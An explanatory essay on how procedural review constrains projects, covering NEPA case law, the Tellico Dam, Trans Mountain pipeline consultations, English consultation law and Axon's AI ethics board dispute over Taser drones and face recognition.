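Agencies first screen projects to decide whether they need review and how much. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) covers only what a federal agency builds, funds or approves, so it doesn't apply to a warehouse on private land that needs no federal permit. Routine actions, such as maintaining a trail, fall under "categorical exclusions" and need little or no study. If an agency is unsure whether a project's effects will be significant, it writes a short environmental assessment. It then either issues a finding of no significant impact or prepares a full environmental impact statement. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2014 that about 95 percent of reviews were exclusions and less than 1 percent were full statements.

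To prepare a full statement, the agency announces the project, asks the public what to study, and compares alternatives, including doing nothing. Traditionally, it then published a draft, took comments, and answered them in a final statement. Finally, the agency makes its decision and explains it in writing.

The Forest Service went through these steps for a ski resort proposed at Sandy Butte, a mountain in Washington State. In its study, the agency compared five levels of development, from none to 16 lifts serving 10,500 skiers at once, and predicted that 31 of 75 animal species would decline. It circulated the draft to critics, including the state's game department, and added their views to the final document. It then decided to issue the permit. The dispute led to the U.S. Supreme Court's ruling in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), one of four rulings that settled how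 much NEPA requires.

### How courts came to enforce only the process

NEPA contains both a broad policy of protecting the environment and a list of procedures, and at first it was unclear which judges would enforce. The first major ruling was the D.C. Circuit's *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee, Inc. v. U.S. Atomic Energy Commission* (1971). The commission, which licensed nuclear plants, required its staff to prepare an environmental study, but the study only had to "accompany" the application, and hearing boards would ignore environmental issues unless somebody raised them. The court held that this made "a mockery of the Act" and sent the rules back to the commission.

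The judges reasoned from the law's wording. The policy section requires agencies to use all "practicable" means, which leaves them discretion, but agencies must follow the procedures "to the fullest extent possible", so delay and expense are no excuse for skipping them. The judges also thought it unrealistic to expect an outsider with enough information, energy and money to object every time. They thought a court could probably overturn a decision on its substance, but only if the decision was arbitrary or clearly gave the environment too little weight.

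The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Strycker's Bay Neighborhood Council v. Karlen* (1980) left courts little room to reject a project because of its environmental effects. The federal housing department had chosen a site in Manhattan for low-income housing. An appeals court ruled that the department should have given decisive weight to environmental factors, which it took to include crowding low-income housing into one area, and should not have treated the delay of moving to another site as decisive. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling. It held that a court's only role was to make sure the agency had considered the environmental consequences, and that the department had clearly done so.

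The opponents of the housing lost, but the litigation delayed apartments for people who needed them. An injunction had blocked the tower since 1975, and the case went through six decisions in almost six years, according to *NEPA, Tipping and the Siting of Low-Income Public Housing*.

In the ski resort case, the appeals court had tried another way of making NEPA limit agencies' decisions, by requiring the Forest Service to adopt a complete plan for reducing the harm before it issued a permit. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that requirement, writing that NEPA forbids "uninformed—rather than unwise" action. An agency must discuss ways to reduce the harm in reasonable detail, because otherwise nobody can judge how serious the harm is, but it need not carry them out. The Forest Service could lawfully have approved the resort even if it expected to lose the whole local herd of mule deer.

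The same opinion described the procedures as almost certain to affect what agencies decide. The procedures give officials information before the money is spent, and they give the public something to criticize. The justices offered no data for their prediction about agency decisions.

The most recent ruling concerned an 88-mile railroad to carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. The Surface Transportation Board held six public meetings, collected more than 1,900 comments and wrote a study of over 3,600 pages before approving the line in December 2021. The study noted, but did not fully analyze, the extra drilling and refining that the railroad might cause. The D.C. Circuit threw out the study and the approval, largely for that reason.

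In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed on two grounds. Courts must defer to an agency's reasonable choices about what to study and in how much detail, and an agency need not study the effects of separate projects, especially ones it has no power to regulate. All eight participating justices agreed on the result, but three would have relied on the narrower ground that the Board had no authority to refuse a railroad because of what others did with the oil.

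The opinion's remarks on remedy could matter more than either holding. Even if a study falls short, a court need not cancel the project's approval unless there is reason to think the agency might have refused the project after a proper study. Opponents used to sue in the hope that a court would cancel the approval and halt the project again. Now they may prove that a study was faulty and get only a better study of a railroad already under construction. The test spares projects from losing years over omissions that would not have changed the decision. But the judge has to guess how an agency would have reacted to information that nobody collected.

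*The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County* (Kranz and Perls, 2025) describes the ruling as narrowing what agencies must review. Its effect on the standard that judges apply is less clear. Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) left open whether the justices had clarified that standard, modified it or announced a new one.

### The dam and the fish

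The Tellico Dam in Tennessee was subject to both a procedural duty and a substantive one, which makes it an unusually good case for comparing the two. The Tennessee Valley Authority began building it in 1967. Opponents sued under NEPA, and a court stopped the work in 1972 because the agency had no adequate impact statement. The agency then wrote one, and in late 1973 the court found it satisfactory and lifted the order.

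A few months before that, a zoologist exploring the river had found a three-inch fish, the snail darter, that appeared to live nowhere else. In December 1973 Congress passed the Endangered Species Act, which forbids federal agencies from jeopardizing the survival of an endangered species. Opponents sued again. By the trial in 1976 the dam was about 80 percent complete. The trial judge calculated that $53 million of the $78 million already spent would be lost if the dam never opened, and he let it go ahead. In *TVA v. Hill* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court ordered the agency to stop, because Congress had meant to halt extinctions whatever the cost and had made no exception for projects already under way.

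The Endangered Species Act stopped the dam regardless of how good its environmental review was, whereas NEPA had only delayed it until the review was adequate. The NEPA lawsuit may still have helped the later Endangered Species Act lawsuit. Without the NEPA injunction, which interrupted construction for nearly two years, the reservoir might have flooded the fish's habitat before anyone noticed the fish, or before the law protecting it existed.

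The victory over the Tellico Dam lasted about fifteen months. Congress first created a cabinet-level Endangered Species Committee, which could exempt a project if it found that there was no reasonable alternative and that the project's benefits clearly outweighed those of options that would spare the species. In January 1979 the committee unanimously refused to exempt Tellico, because developing the valley around a free-flowing river looked about as valuable as finishing the dam, according to the Department of the Interior's *Endangered Species Committee Completes Report on Grayrocks and Tellico* (1979). That September the Senate voted 48 to 44 to accept a clause in a spending bill that exempted the dam from the Endangered Species Act and every other federal law, a vote recorded in *Endangered Species* (1979) by the campaign group League of Conservation Voters. President Carter signed the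 bill, and the dam opened within months. Biologists had moved some of the fish to other rivers, and the species survived.

The Tellico case suggests that a binding limit can stop a project that its sponsor badly wants and has nearly finished, which no duty to consult had done there. But it also suggests that the limit lasts only until someone with authority over the rule changes it, and that a large sunk cost gives them a reason to. Overriding the limit still took an act of Congress and a recorded vote, while an agency that wanted to override objections under NEPA would have needed only to record that it had considered them.

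Exemptions can also be easier to get than that. On 31 March 2026 the Endangered Species Committee voted unanimously to exempt oil and gas activities in the Gulf of Mexico, its first exemption in more than 30 years and the first ever on national security grounds (Congressional Research Service, *ESA “God Squad” Exemption for Gulf Oil and Gas Activities*, 2026). Once the defense secretary finds an exemption necessary for national security, the statute requires the committee to grant it without weighing costs and benefits. The committee's order includes existing measures to avoid or reduce harm in the exempted activities, so some protection formally remains (Endangered Species Committee, 2026). In June a federal judge dismissed a lawsuit over the government's 2025 analysis of those activities because the exemption had made the case moot (Farah, *Court dismisses lawsuit over Gulf oil and gas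 analysis*, 2026).

Cases like Tellico are rare even where the prohibition applies. Jacob Malcom and Ya-Wei Li examined 88,290 consultations between federal agencies and the Fish and Wildlife Service from 2008 to 2015. The service concluded in only two that a project would jeopardize a species, and it stopped no projects. The limit may seldom constrain anybody, or agencies may redesign projects beforehand because they know the service can reject them. We can't tell which from the number of refusals, and the same problem affects all the evidence on NEPA.

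### How often opponents sue and how long reviews take

John Ruple and Kayla Race reviewed 1,499 federal court cases from the early 2000s onward and estimated that about one NEPA decision in 450 led to litigation. Michael Bennon and Devon Wilson found a much higher rate among large energy and transportation projects. Of 355 such projects that completed a full impact statement between 2010 and 2018, 28 percent faced lawsuits. The rate was 50 percent for pipelines and nearly two-thirds for solar projects.

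The two figures are compatible because they have different denominators. Suppose agencies carry out 10,000 reviews, 80 of them full statements, and opponents sue over 28 percent of the full statements and nothing else. That makes about 22 lawsuits, or one for every 450 reviews. Defenders of NEPA tend to cite the low figure and its critics the high one, which is the relevant figure for a company planning a pipeline.

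The Breakthrough Institute, a research group that favors faster permitting, examined 387 NEPA cases that reached the federal appeals courts between 2013 and 2022 and found that agencies won about 80 percent of them. On average, 4.2 years passed between the publication of the disputed review and the end of the appeal. These cases are not a random sample of disputes, because agencies may settle or redo the reviews they expect to lose. Even when the agency wins, a lawsuit can delay a project if the builder's lenders will not release money while the case is open.

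Full statements take years even without a lawsuit. The White House's Council on Environmental Quality examined 1,276 statements completed from 2010 to 2018 and found that the time from the first announcement to the decision averaged 4.5 years, with a median of 3.5. A quarter took less than 2.2 years and another quarter more than six. The environmental study doesn't cause all of that delay, since a project may also be waiting for funding, for another permit, or for its sponsor to settle on a design. Most reviews are far quicker. Forrest Fleischman and colleagues examined 33,976 Forest Service decisions from 2005 to 2018 and found a median of 131 days. Fewer than 2 percent of those decisions needed a full statement.

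There is no comparable count of projects that sponsors withdrew or redesigned because of a review. The Government Accountability Office found in 2014 that most agencies did not routinely track even the number or cost of their reviews, and that the benefits were even harder to measure. A sponsor who cancels a project may blame the review when the actual reason was something else, such as the price of steel. Bad designs that engineers drop before the review paperwork begins are not announced.

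### Delay, redesign and permit conditions

A review can affect a project in three ways, and they have little in common.

Delay affects which projects are built through D, the cost of waiting in the earlier decision rule. Suppose a small wind farm would earn its owner $20 million, and each year of waiting costs $6 million in land options, staff and lawyers. After three years the project is still worth $2 million, but after four it is worth −$4 million and the owner gives up. The owner of a mine that would earn $200 million can wait much longer, even if the mine does ten times as much damage. Delay therefore stops projects with small profits, whether or not they are harmful.

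The Kensington gold mine in Alaska shows that a valuable project can go ahead despite long delays and litigation. Driggs, Thomas and Granier, lawyers who have represented mining interests, blame NEPA delays and litigation for a 17-year wait before the mine began production. But NEPA can't account for the whole wait, because the lawsuit over the mine that reached the Supreme Court in 2009 was about a Clean Water Act permit to put mine waste in a lake.

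Redesign, the effect NEPA's supporters value most, often happens before anyone outside the agency sees a document. An agency planning a road that would damage a wetland may have to spend years on a full statement, but if it moves the road and promises to restore what it disturbs, it can find that the impact is not significant and finish in months. The legal scholar Bradley Karkkainen argued in 2002 that this incentive had become one of NEPA's main effects, as agencies added protective measures to stay below the threshold for a full statement. He also considered it a weakness that agencies seldom checked afterward whether the measures worked.

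In *Making Bureaucracies Think* (1984), the political scientist Serge Taylor described how NEPA brought environmental specialists into the Forest Service and the Army Corps of Engineers, agencies run by foresters and engineers. He found that these specialists had more influence when outsiders could challenge a poor study in court. This fits the theory of McCubbins and colleagues that procedures work by giving particular groups more power, although here one of the groups is inside the agency.

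Studies from other countries also find that assessment leads to changes in projects more often than refusals. Matthew Cashmore and colleagues reviewed the international research in 2004 and concluded that assessment had a moderate influence on designs and approvals, mostly through fine-tuning. Adam Barker and Christopher Wood compared eight European Union countries and found that changes to projects were common but seldom major. In Denmark, Per Christensen, Lone Kørnøv and Eskild Holm Nielsen found that developers also improved projects during screening, before the decision on whether a full assessment was necessary. Much of this work relies on interviews with officials and consultants who carry out assessments, and who know the projects well but have some reason to believe that their work matters.

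A commitment to reduce harm becomes binding only if the agency writes it into something enforceable, such as the permit. The ski resort's study relied on the county to limit wood stoves and fireplaces, because most of the expected smoke would come from houses built around the resort. The Forest Service had no power to make the county set those limits, and under the U.S. Supreme Court's ruling, NEPA did not require it to get a guarantee.

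At Grayrocks, a dam in Wyoming, the commitments had legal force. The State of Nebraska and two environmental groups sued because the dam would take water from a river system on which the endangered whooping crane depended. They persuaded a court to halt construction, partly because the impact statement was inadequate. The builders then settled, accepting a cap on their annual water use, agreeing to release water at set times, and paying for a $7.5 million trust fund to maintain the cranes' habitat. The Department of the Interior reported that the Endangered Species Committee exempted Grayrocks on the same day it denied Tellico an exemption, on condition that the builders carry out these measures whatever became of the settlement. The threat of the species law no doubt helped secure the limits, and it is hard to say what the plaintiffs would have won by challenging the impact statement alone.

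The value of a study also depends on whether its predictions are right. In 1991, Ralf Buckley checked the testable predictions in Australian impact statements and found an average accuracy of 44 percent. Predictions were less accurate where the actual harm was greater than predicted. An agency that has to predict every impact once, before construction, and never checks afterward will miss much of what it would find if the permit required monitoring.

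### Paperwork or roadblock?

NEPA's critics disagree about whether it constrains projects too little or too much. Many environmental lawyers think it became a ritual after the ski resort case, because an agency can predict the loss of a deer herd, publish the prediction and approve the project anyway. Schiff and Yates, writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, argue that some lower courts turned a purely procedural duty into a powerful tool for defeating infrastructure. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed with much of that argument in 2025. It complained that fear of litigation had led agencies to write ever longer studies, and that opponents had used NEPA even against wind and solar farms.

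Both can be right because they describe different projects, which can fare differently even under the same statute and with equally good studies. A state may have wanted a highway for twenty years and already set aside public money for it. Its sponsor can wait for a long study and has no intention of changing the route, so the study is a formality. A solar farm of the same size may depend on a tax credit that expires in two years and an option on land that expires in three. One well-funded neighbor with a plausible lawsuit can stop it by delaying it past those deadlines, even though the courts would probably have upheld the review.

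Winning in court is also a poor guide to what gets built. Supporters of the ski area at Sandy Butte won a unanimous Supreme Court ruling, but the ski area was never built. Opponents of the Tellico Dam won their case, but the dam was still completed and flooded the valley.

Delay is the wrong way to protect the environment if it mainly stops the least profitable projects. That is a good argument for deadlines, but a weaker one for removing the power to cancel an approval, because redesign depends on that power. An agency has less reason to listen to its own biologists if it knows that a bad study will have no consequences. It is also a mistake to count every year of delay as a loss. At Tellico, the interruption gave people time to discover something important that nobody had known when construction began.

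### The law in 2025 and 2026

Congress set firmer limits in 2023. A full environmental impact statement may normally be no longer than 150 pages, excluding appendices, and must be finished within two years unless the agency extends the deadline. Since then, all three branches of government have cut NEPA back.

For more than four decades, regulations from the Council on Environmental Quality set the details for every federal agency. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the 1977 order behind them and told the council to propose withdrawing them. The council removed them that April and confirmed the decision in January 2026. Each agency now follows its own procedures. Several no longer have to publish a draft statement for comment, although the statute still requires them to invite comments when they announce that they will prepare a statement. Without a draft, the public can make suggestions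 before the analysis exists but loses the stage at which it could respond to the agency's findings, so the process is closer to giving notice than to consultation.

Congress also let project sponsors pay for faster reviews. Under the budget law of July 2025, a sponsor who pays 125 percent of a review's expected cost is entitled to a full environmental impact statement within a year or a shorter assessment within six months. In December 2025 the House of Representatives passed the SPEED Act by 221 votes to 196. The bill would give opponents 150 days to sue, instead of the usual six years, and would generally leave an approval in force while an agency corrected a faulty review. The second provision would put into statute much of what the U.S. Supreme Court had said about remedies.

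AI data centers have mostly not been subject to NEPA, because companies tend to build them on private land with private money. A July 2025 executive order aims to keep it that way. It directs agencies to look for categorical exclusions that would cover data centers, and it establishes a presumption that federal funding for less than half of a project's cost does not trigger a review.

Opponents have therefore turned to state and foreign law. The Minnesota Center for Environmental Advocacy has sued several cities under that state's environmental review law, arguing that they approved generic reviews that told residents too little about the planned data centers. In England, the government approved a large data center at Iver, west of London, in July 2025, after deciding that it did not need an environmental impact assessment. Two campaign groups challenged the decision, and in January 2026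 the government conceded that it had made an error at this screening stage and that the permission should not stand. The concession reopened the decision, but ministers could still approve the same data center after an assessment.

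## When a court strikes down a consultation, does the final decision change?

An official who loses a lawsuit over a flawed procedure usually gets to decide again, like the ministers in the Iver case. American agencies can also decide again after losing a NEPA case, and so can French employers after a court suspends an AI tool. In two well-documented disputes, over a Canadian oil pipeline and British nuclear policy, governments repeated the consultation and reached the same decision. Some of the pipeline's opponents gained a good deal from the second round, but the opponents of nuclear power gained little.

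### The duty to consult in Canada

Canadian governments must consult Indigenous peoples before doing anything that could harm their rights, including rights they claim but have not yet proved. The main precedent is the Supreme Court of Canada's *Haida Nation v. B.C. (Minister of Forests)* (2004), a dispute over a logging license on land the Haida claimed. How much the government must consult depends on the strength of the claim and the seriousness of the possible harm. At the low end, it may only have to give notice, share information and discuss any concerns. At the high end, it must carry out "deep consultation", which may include giving the group a formal role in the process and written reasons showing how its concerns affected the decision.

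The government must act in good faith and may have to change its plans, which Canadian law calls accommodation. But it has no duty to reach agreement, and a group with an unproven claim has no veto. Even when a group has an established right, the government needs its consent only in some cases. Only the government has the duty to consult, although it may delegate parts of the work to a company.

### Two approvals of one pipeline

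In 2013 Trans Mountain applied to add 987 kilometers of pipeline between Edmonton, Alberta, and the Vancouver area. The expansion would nearly triple the system's capacity and raise the number of tankers loading at its terminal from about five a month to 34. The federal cabinet approved it in November 2016, subject to 157 conditions, according to Trans Mountain. Several First Nations, two cities and two environmental groups sued.

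The Federal Court of Appeal quashed the approval in August 2018, in *Tsleil-Waututh Nation v. Canada*. Dawson (2018), the judge who wrote the opinion, found that the regulator, the National Energy Board, had wrongly left tanker traffic out of its assessment. The government had chosen a suitable consultation process and acted in good faith, but in the last stage its officials failed to engage with what the First Nations told them. The officials also wrongly believed that cabinet could not add to the conditions the regulator had recommended. The court said the consultation lacked someone with "the confidence of Cabinet" who could discuss changes (quoted by the law firm Fasken, 2018).

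For the second round, the government authorized its negotiators to agree to accommodations and appointed Frank Iacobucci, a former Supreme Court judge, to oversee them. Ministers held 46 meetings with more than 65 Indigenous groups, according to the cabinet order in the Canada Gazette (2019). Cabinet approved the project again on 18 June 2019. The cost and opening dates in the table come from the Government of Canada's *Building the Trans Mountain Expansion Project* (2020), and the count of new programs comes from its *What informed the Government decision*.

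| | First approval, November 2016 | Second approval, June 2019 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Environmental finding | Significant harm unlikely | Significant harm likely, but justified |
| Conditions on the company | 157 | 156, including six that cabinet amended |
| Accommodation | Officials thought cabinet could not add conditions | Eight new programs, including one for quieter ships |
| Route near Coldwater's aquifer | Coldwater would have to prove another route was better | The company must justify its route and study another |
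| Estimated cost | C$7.4 billion (2017 estimate) | C$12.6 billion (2020 estimate) |
| Expected opening | December 2019 | Late 2022 |

The decision stayed the same even though the environmental finding got worse. Once the regulator included the tankers in its assessment, it concluded that they would probably do significant harm to an endangered population of killer whales and to Indigenous cultural practices connected with them. Cabinet accepted this finding but judged that the project's benefits justified the harm. By then the federal government also owned the pipeline, which it had bought from Kinder Morgan for C$4.5 billion in 2018.

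Four First Nations applicants challenged the second approval, arguing that this ownership had settled the outcome in advance. The Federal Court of Appeal (2020) found no evidence of that and dismissed their case in *Coldwater First Nation v. Canada*. It called the new consultation "anything but a rubber-stamping exercise" because it had led to amended conditions. It also warned that too strict a standard of consultation would amount to a veto. The Supreme Court refused to hear an appeal later that year (docket for *Coldwater Indian Band, et al. v. Attorney General of Canada, et al.*).

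The judges gave weight to a "broad consensus," since more than 120 of the 129 Indigenous groups invited to take part supported the project or did not oppose it. A group that did not oppose the project may not have consented to it, because it may have thought opposition was hopeless. The company had signed benefit agreements with 43 groups by June 2019, the same number Kinder Morgan had reported before the 2018 ruling, so the second consultation had apparently not added any by then. By February 2020, the company had agreements with 58 groups, worth more than C$500 million in total.

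### What Coldwater gained

The Coldwater Indian Band, with about 850 members, draws its drinking water from an aquifer near the approved route. During the first consultation, it learned it would have to prove that a different route was better. A technical expert told the band he knew of no case where a study done after approval had moved a pipeline out of its corridor. In the second consultation, the burden of proof shifted to the company, which also had to complete a groundwater study and examine a route to the west.

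Coldwater wanted the study finished before cabinet approved anything, but it lost on that point in 2020. The judges remarked that Coldwater had begun to object to the western route too, once the company seemed willing to consider it. Yet three months after the Supreme Court declined to hear Coldwater's appeal, Trans Mountain applied to use that route, partly at the band's request. The Canada Energy Regulator, the board's successor, approved the change in its *Reasons for Decision* (2021) as an accommodation, which almost nobody opposed. The new section is 2.85 kilometers longer and crosses the Coldwater River twice, which slightly raises the overall risk of a spill, but it is safer for the aquifer. Chief Lee Spahan said he was happy with it, according to CFJC Today's *Alternate route approved for Trans Mountain south of Merritt* (2021).

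Coldwater lost its second case but still got the western route. The first case probably helped, because it led to a repeated consultation, which produced the duties that kept that route under study.

Near the end of construction, the Stk'emlúpsemc te Secwépemc Nation, one of the winners in 2018, had the opposite experience. It objected when the company wanted to abandon an agreed route and tunneling method at Pípsell, an area of spiritual importance to it, but the Canada Energy Regulator (2023) sided with the company. According to CTV News' *Regulator provides its reasons for Trans Mountain route change ruling*, the company had struggled to tunnel through the rock and argued that a refusal would mean a long delay and many hundreds of millions of dollars in extra costs.

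### How much did the second consultation cost?

The pipeline opened on 1 May 2024 at an estimated cost of C$34.2 billion, according to the Parliamentary Budget Officer. Consultation explains only part of the increase. When the estimate rose to C$12.6 billion, the company's chief executive blamed court and regulatory delays, as well as steel, land, labor, security and Indigenous accommodations (Nickel, 2020, *Trans Mountain pipeline cost jumps by two-thirds to C$12.6 billion*). The Government of Canada also said the 2017 estimate had lacked a final engineering assessment. About four-fifths of the total increase came after February 2020, when the second consultation was already over.

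Construction resumed just under a year after the 2018 ruling, but the pipeline opened more than four years late. The delay after the ruling may have been unusually expensive because it pushed more of the work into the pandemic and the 2021 floods in British Columbia.

A private owner might not have waited. Kinder Morgan suspended most spending on the expansion in April 2018, citing political opposition, and agreed to sell the next month. The sale closed the day after the court quashed the approval. Without a buyer, Kinder Morgan could well have abandoned the project.

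### What English courts require

English law applies similar tests to consultations by public bodies. They come from a 1985 case about school closures, *R v Brent London Borough Council, ex parte Gunning*, and the UK Supreme Court endorsed them in 2014. Under these Gunning principles, a public body must:

- consult while its proposals are still at a formative stage;
- give enough information for people to make an intelligent response;
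- allow enough time to respond; and
- conscientiously take the responses into account before deciding.

Suppose a council wants to close a library. It would break the first rule if it had already sold the building, the second if it hid the running costs, the third if it allowed only ten days in August for replies, and the fourth if councillors voted before anyone had read them. A judge can check this from dates and documents without deciding whether the town needs a library. If the council follows all four rules, it may still close the library, because Parliament gave that choice to elected councillors.

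Procedure and merits aren't fully separate, since a judge who decides what information people needed is also deciding what mattered to the choice. The fourth rule is the hardest to enforce because a council can summarize every objection fairly, answer each one, and still do what it always meant to do.

### Two consultations on nuclear power

In 2003 the British government promised "the fullest public consultation" before any decision to build new nuclear power stations. It held a twelve-week consultation on energy policy in early 2006 and announced that July that new nuclear plants had a role to play. Greenpeace sued, and in February 2007 Mr Justice Sullivan ruled that the consultation had been seriously flawed and the decision was unlawful. The consultation paper had read like a preliminary survey of issues. It contained little of substance on the cost of nuclear power and gave misleading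 information about waste. Important material had appeared only after the consultation closed, too late for anyone to respond.

No statute had required this consultation. The court enforced the promise because public bodies must generally honor the expectations they create about procedure. That doctrine doesn't normally bind private companies.

Tony Blair, then prime minister, said the ruling "won't affect the policy at all", and he was right. The second consultation ran for twenty weeks from May 2007. It gave much fuller information and stated the government's preliminary view in favor of allowing new plants. English law lets a government consult on a preferred option if the decision is still open. Greenpeace and other groups thought the decision wasn't open, and withdrew in September. In January 2008 the government confirmed that energy companies could build nuclear plants. Later that year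 a market research standards body upheld Greenpeace's complaint that some of the material for the public meetings was misleading.

Greenpeace's lawsuit led to an eleven-month delay and a better-informed debate. The delay probably made little difference to when the first new plant, Hinkley Point C, was built, because its developer did not make a final investment decision until 2016. Nor did the lawsuit lead to the requirement that developers pay for decommissioning and their share of waste disposal, which the government had already announced in 2006.

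### When the second decision was different

Repeating the process can also save a service that the first decision would have closed. In 2012 a committee of English health authorities decided to end children's heart surgery in Leeds and concentrate it in fewer hospitals. It had published each hospital's total score from an expert assessment but withheld the detailed scores. In March 2013 the High Court ruled that this was unfair, because Leeds couldn't properly challenge its assessment without them, and quashed the decision. An independent panel then criticized the whole plan, and the health secretary halted it. After a new review and another consultation, NHS England decided in 2017 to keep surgery at Leeds.

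In 2016, Canada's Federal Court of Appeal quashed the approval of another pipeline to the Pacific, Northern Gateway. OKT Law, a firm that acts for Indigenous clients, considers the consultation in that case essentially the same as the first one for Trans Mountain. Cabinet rejected Northern Gateway that November without consulting again, on the same day it first approved Trans Mountain.

In both cases, someone else made the second decision. A reorganization of the health service had abolished the authorities behind the Leeds plan, and Justin Trudeau, who opposed Northern Gateway, had replaced the prime minister whose cabinet approved it. By contrast, Trudeau's cabinet approved Trans Mountain both times, and Labour was in office for both decisions on nuclear power. Four cases can't establish a rule, but they suggest that delay helps opponents partly because a committed decision-maker may be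 gone before the second decision.

### Consultation and consent

Many Indigenous organizations want a right to free, prior and informed consent. Much like the Gunning principles, "free, prior and informed" describes a fair process, held without coercion, before the decision and with adequate information. Only the consent requirement could give Indigenous peoples the right to decide.

International law is divided on whether the final decision must change. Under the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007), states must consult "in order to obtain" consent before approving projects that affect Indigenous land. Governments often read this as a duty only to seek consent, but the declaration forbids relocation without it. In *Saramaka People v. Suriname* (2007), the Inter-American Court of Human Rights required consent for large projects with a major impact on the Saramaka's territory.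 Canada passed a law to implement the declaration in 2021, after the *Coldwater* ruling, so that ruling does not settle what the declaration adds in Canada.

A consent right also requires deciding who holds it. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright writes that consent "remains elusive" when First Nations disagree internally or with each other. If each of the 129 groups consulted on Trans Mountain had a veto and an independent 1 percent chance of using it, the chance that all would agree would be 0.99¹²⁹, or about 27 percent. That is a good argument against giving every group a veto, but a weaker one against giving a veto only to the few communities that would bear the most serious harm.

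Australia's Northern Territory has a narrower consent right. Under a 1976 law, Aboriginal landowners can refuse mineral exploration on their land. But owners who allow exploration generally can't refuse the mine that follows, and the federal government can override a refusal in the national interest.

Most Latin American countries have ratified a 1989 convention that requires governments to consult Indigenous peoples with the aim of reaching agreement. Marcela Torres Wong used fieldwork and case studies to compare consultations over mining, oil and gas in Bolivia, Peru and Mexico. She found that formal consultation tended to end in approval, often with benefits for the community, and that communities that stopped projects relied mainly on mobilization. The communities that take part in consultations may be the ones willing to accept a project, so this doesn't prove that consultation is useless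 to opponents.

Maiah Jaskoski examined thirty major conflicts over resource extraction in Bolivia, Colombia and Peru. She found that communities often organized around the required procedures, and that some blocked mandatory meetings to delay a project. People can therefore use a consultation as leverage even when they expect nothing from the discussion. Because she studied only conflicts, her cases can't show how often consultations settle matters without major conflict.

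### The value of a credible lawsuit

Opponents can benefit from the threat of a lawsuit without filing one. Suppose a year's delay would cost a mining company $100 million, and a community has a 30 percent chance of causing that delay by getting the mine's approval quashed. The expected loss is $30 million, so the company would do better to offer safeguards or payments costing up to that amount, even if it were certain to win approval in the end.

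Repeated court defeats can make a project unattractive. Chile's Supreme Court halted El Morro, a planned copper and gold mine, in 2012 because the authorities had not properly consulted a Diaguita community. Regulators held a new consultation and approved the project again in 2013, but the court revoked that approval in 2014. The next year the owners merged the project with a neighboring deposit, and a decade later they still hadn't built the mine. Falling copper prices may have contributed to the delay as much as the rulings did.

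This bargaining power depends on the remedy. In the 2014 case that endorsed the Gunning principles, the UK Supreme Court found that a London council had consulted unlawfully on cuts to a tax benefit, but did not make it consult again. Since 2015, English judges must normally refuse a remedy if a proper process would very likely have led to much the same outcome, a rule that resembles the US Supreme Court's recent approach to NEPA. The rule can prevent a futile second consultation like the one on nuclear power. But in early 2013, a judge might reasonably have predicted that a few more pages of scores would not save heart surgery at Leeds.

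## When companies set up advisory bodies and stakeholder forums, whose view prevails?

If a company ignores an advisory body it set up, the advisers usually can't go to court the way Greenpeace did over nuclear power. They can do little more than object in public or resign. Their influence is easiest to judge when they disagree with the company, because a company gives up nothing by taking advice it already agreed with.

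### Axon's ethics board

Axon makes Tasers and is the dominant American supplier of police body cameras. In 2018 it created an AI ethics board of outside academics, lawyers, activists and former police officials. In its first report, in June 2019, the board concluded that face recognition was "not currently reliable enough to ethically justify its use" on body cameras.

Axon accepted the advice. Rick Smith, its chief executive, agreed that face recognition on body cameras raised serious ethical concerns and had technical limits, and ruled it out "at this time", as quoted in Malwarebytes' *Canadian police trialing facial recognition bodycams* (2025). Police agencies wanted the feature, so the decision probably hurt Axon commercially. But Axon also faced pressure from legislators. California's legislature was considering a ban on face recognition in police body cameras, and Massachusetts had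 a bill of its own, according to the ACLU of Northern California's *ACLU Comment on Axon’s Decision to Ban Facial Recognition on Body Cameras*. California enacted a three-year ban that October. The product Axon gave up didn't yet work well, and the ban would soon have stopped Axon from selling it to police in the most populous state.

The board and the company disagreed more sharply over a drone armed with a Taser. The board spent more than a year on the idea, according to The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023). Axon proposed a small pilot in which police would use the drone only where they might otherwise fire a gun. In May 2022 the board voted 8 to 4 against the pilot. According to a summary published by the Policing Project, a center at New York University, the majority took the chance of saving lives seriously but feared that police would misuse the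 weapon and might use force more often. Because the majority knew Axon might go ahead anyway, the board also drew up safeguards, including a ban on autonomous weapons and a requirement that police get approval from legislators first.

Later that month a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Axon announced a much larger plan, to station Taser drones in schools and other public places and link them to live surveillance cameras. The board had never reviewed that use. Nine members, about three-quarters of the board, resigned four days later. They wrote in the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) that they had always understood their role was "advisory only" and that Axon had rejected their advice before, but that this time it had also bypassed its commitment to consult them.

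Axon paused the project as the resignations became public. Smith acknowledged that the company's passion for stopping mass shootings had "led us to move quickly", Government Fleet reported. An 8 to 4 vote had not stopped the larger plan, but a public outcry and a mass resignation did, at least temporarily. Advisers can use this pressure only once, because resigning ends their access to the company's plans. The members who resigned had valued that access, since it let them warn legislators and the public about products that no vendor had yet announced.

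Axon has since expanded its drone business. Smith announced partnerships with several drone companies at an event the following year, according to The Record, and in 2023 Axon bought a maker of military drones. In November 2026 it agreed to invest $1.2 billion in the drone maker Skydio and become its exclusive distributor to public safety agencies in the United States and Canada (SecurityInfoWatch, *Axon to Invest $1.2B in Skydio, Gain Exclusive Public Safety Distribution Rights*, 2026). The deal is meant to expand a service that doesn't require a Taser, in which police send a drone ahead to an emergency call.

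Even a permanent promise from Axon would not have kept weapons of this kind out of schools. Another company's drones, which carry pepper spray and flashing lights to use against a gunman, were due in schools in three states in the school year that began in 2026, according to CBS News' *Schools are testing pepper-spraying, strobe-flashing drones to stop shooters* (2026).

### Face recognition returns

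On 2 December 2025 Axon and the police in Edmonton, Canada, announced a trial of face recognition on body cameras. The software looked for about 7,000 people, most of whom police had flagged as violent, armed or likely to escape. Around 50 officers wore the cameras during daylight hours that month. They didn't learn of any matches, and police analyzed the results later at the station, the Associated Press reported in a story carried by Sentinel Colorado.

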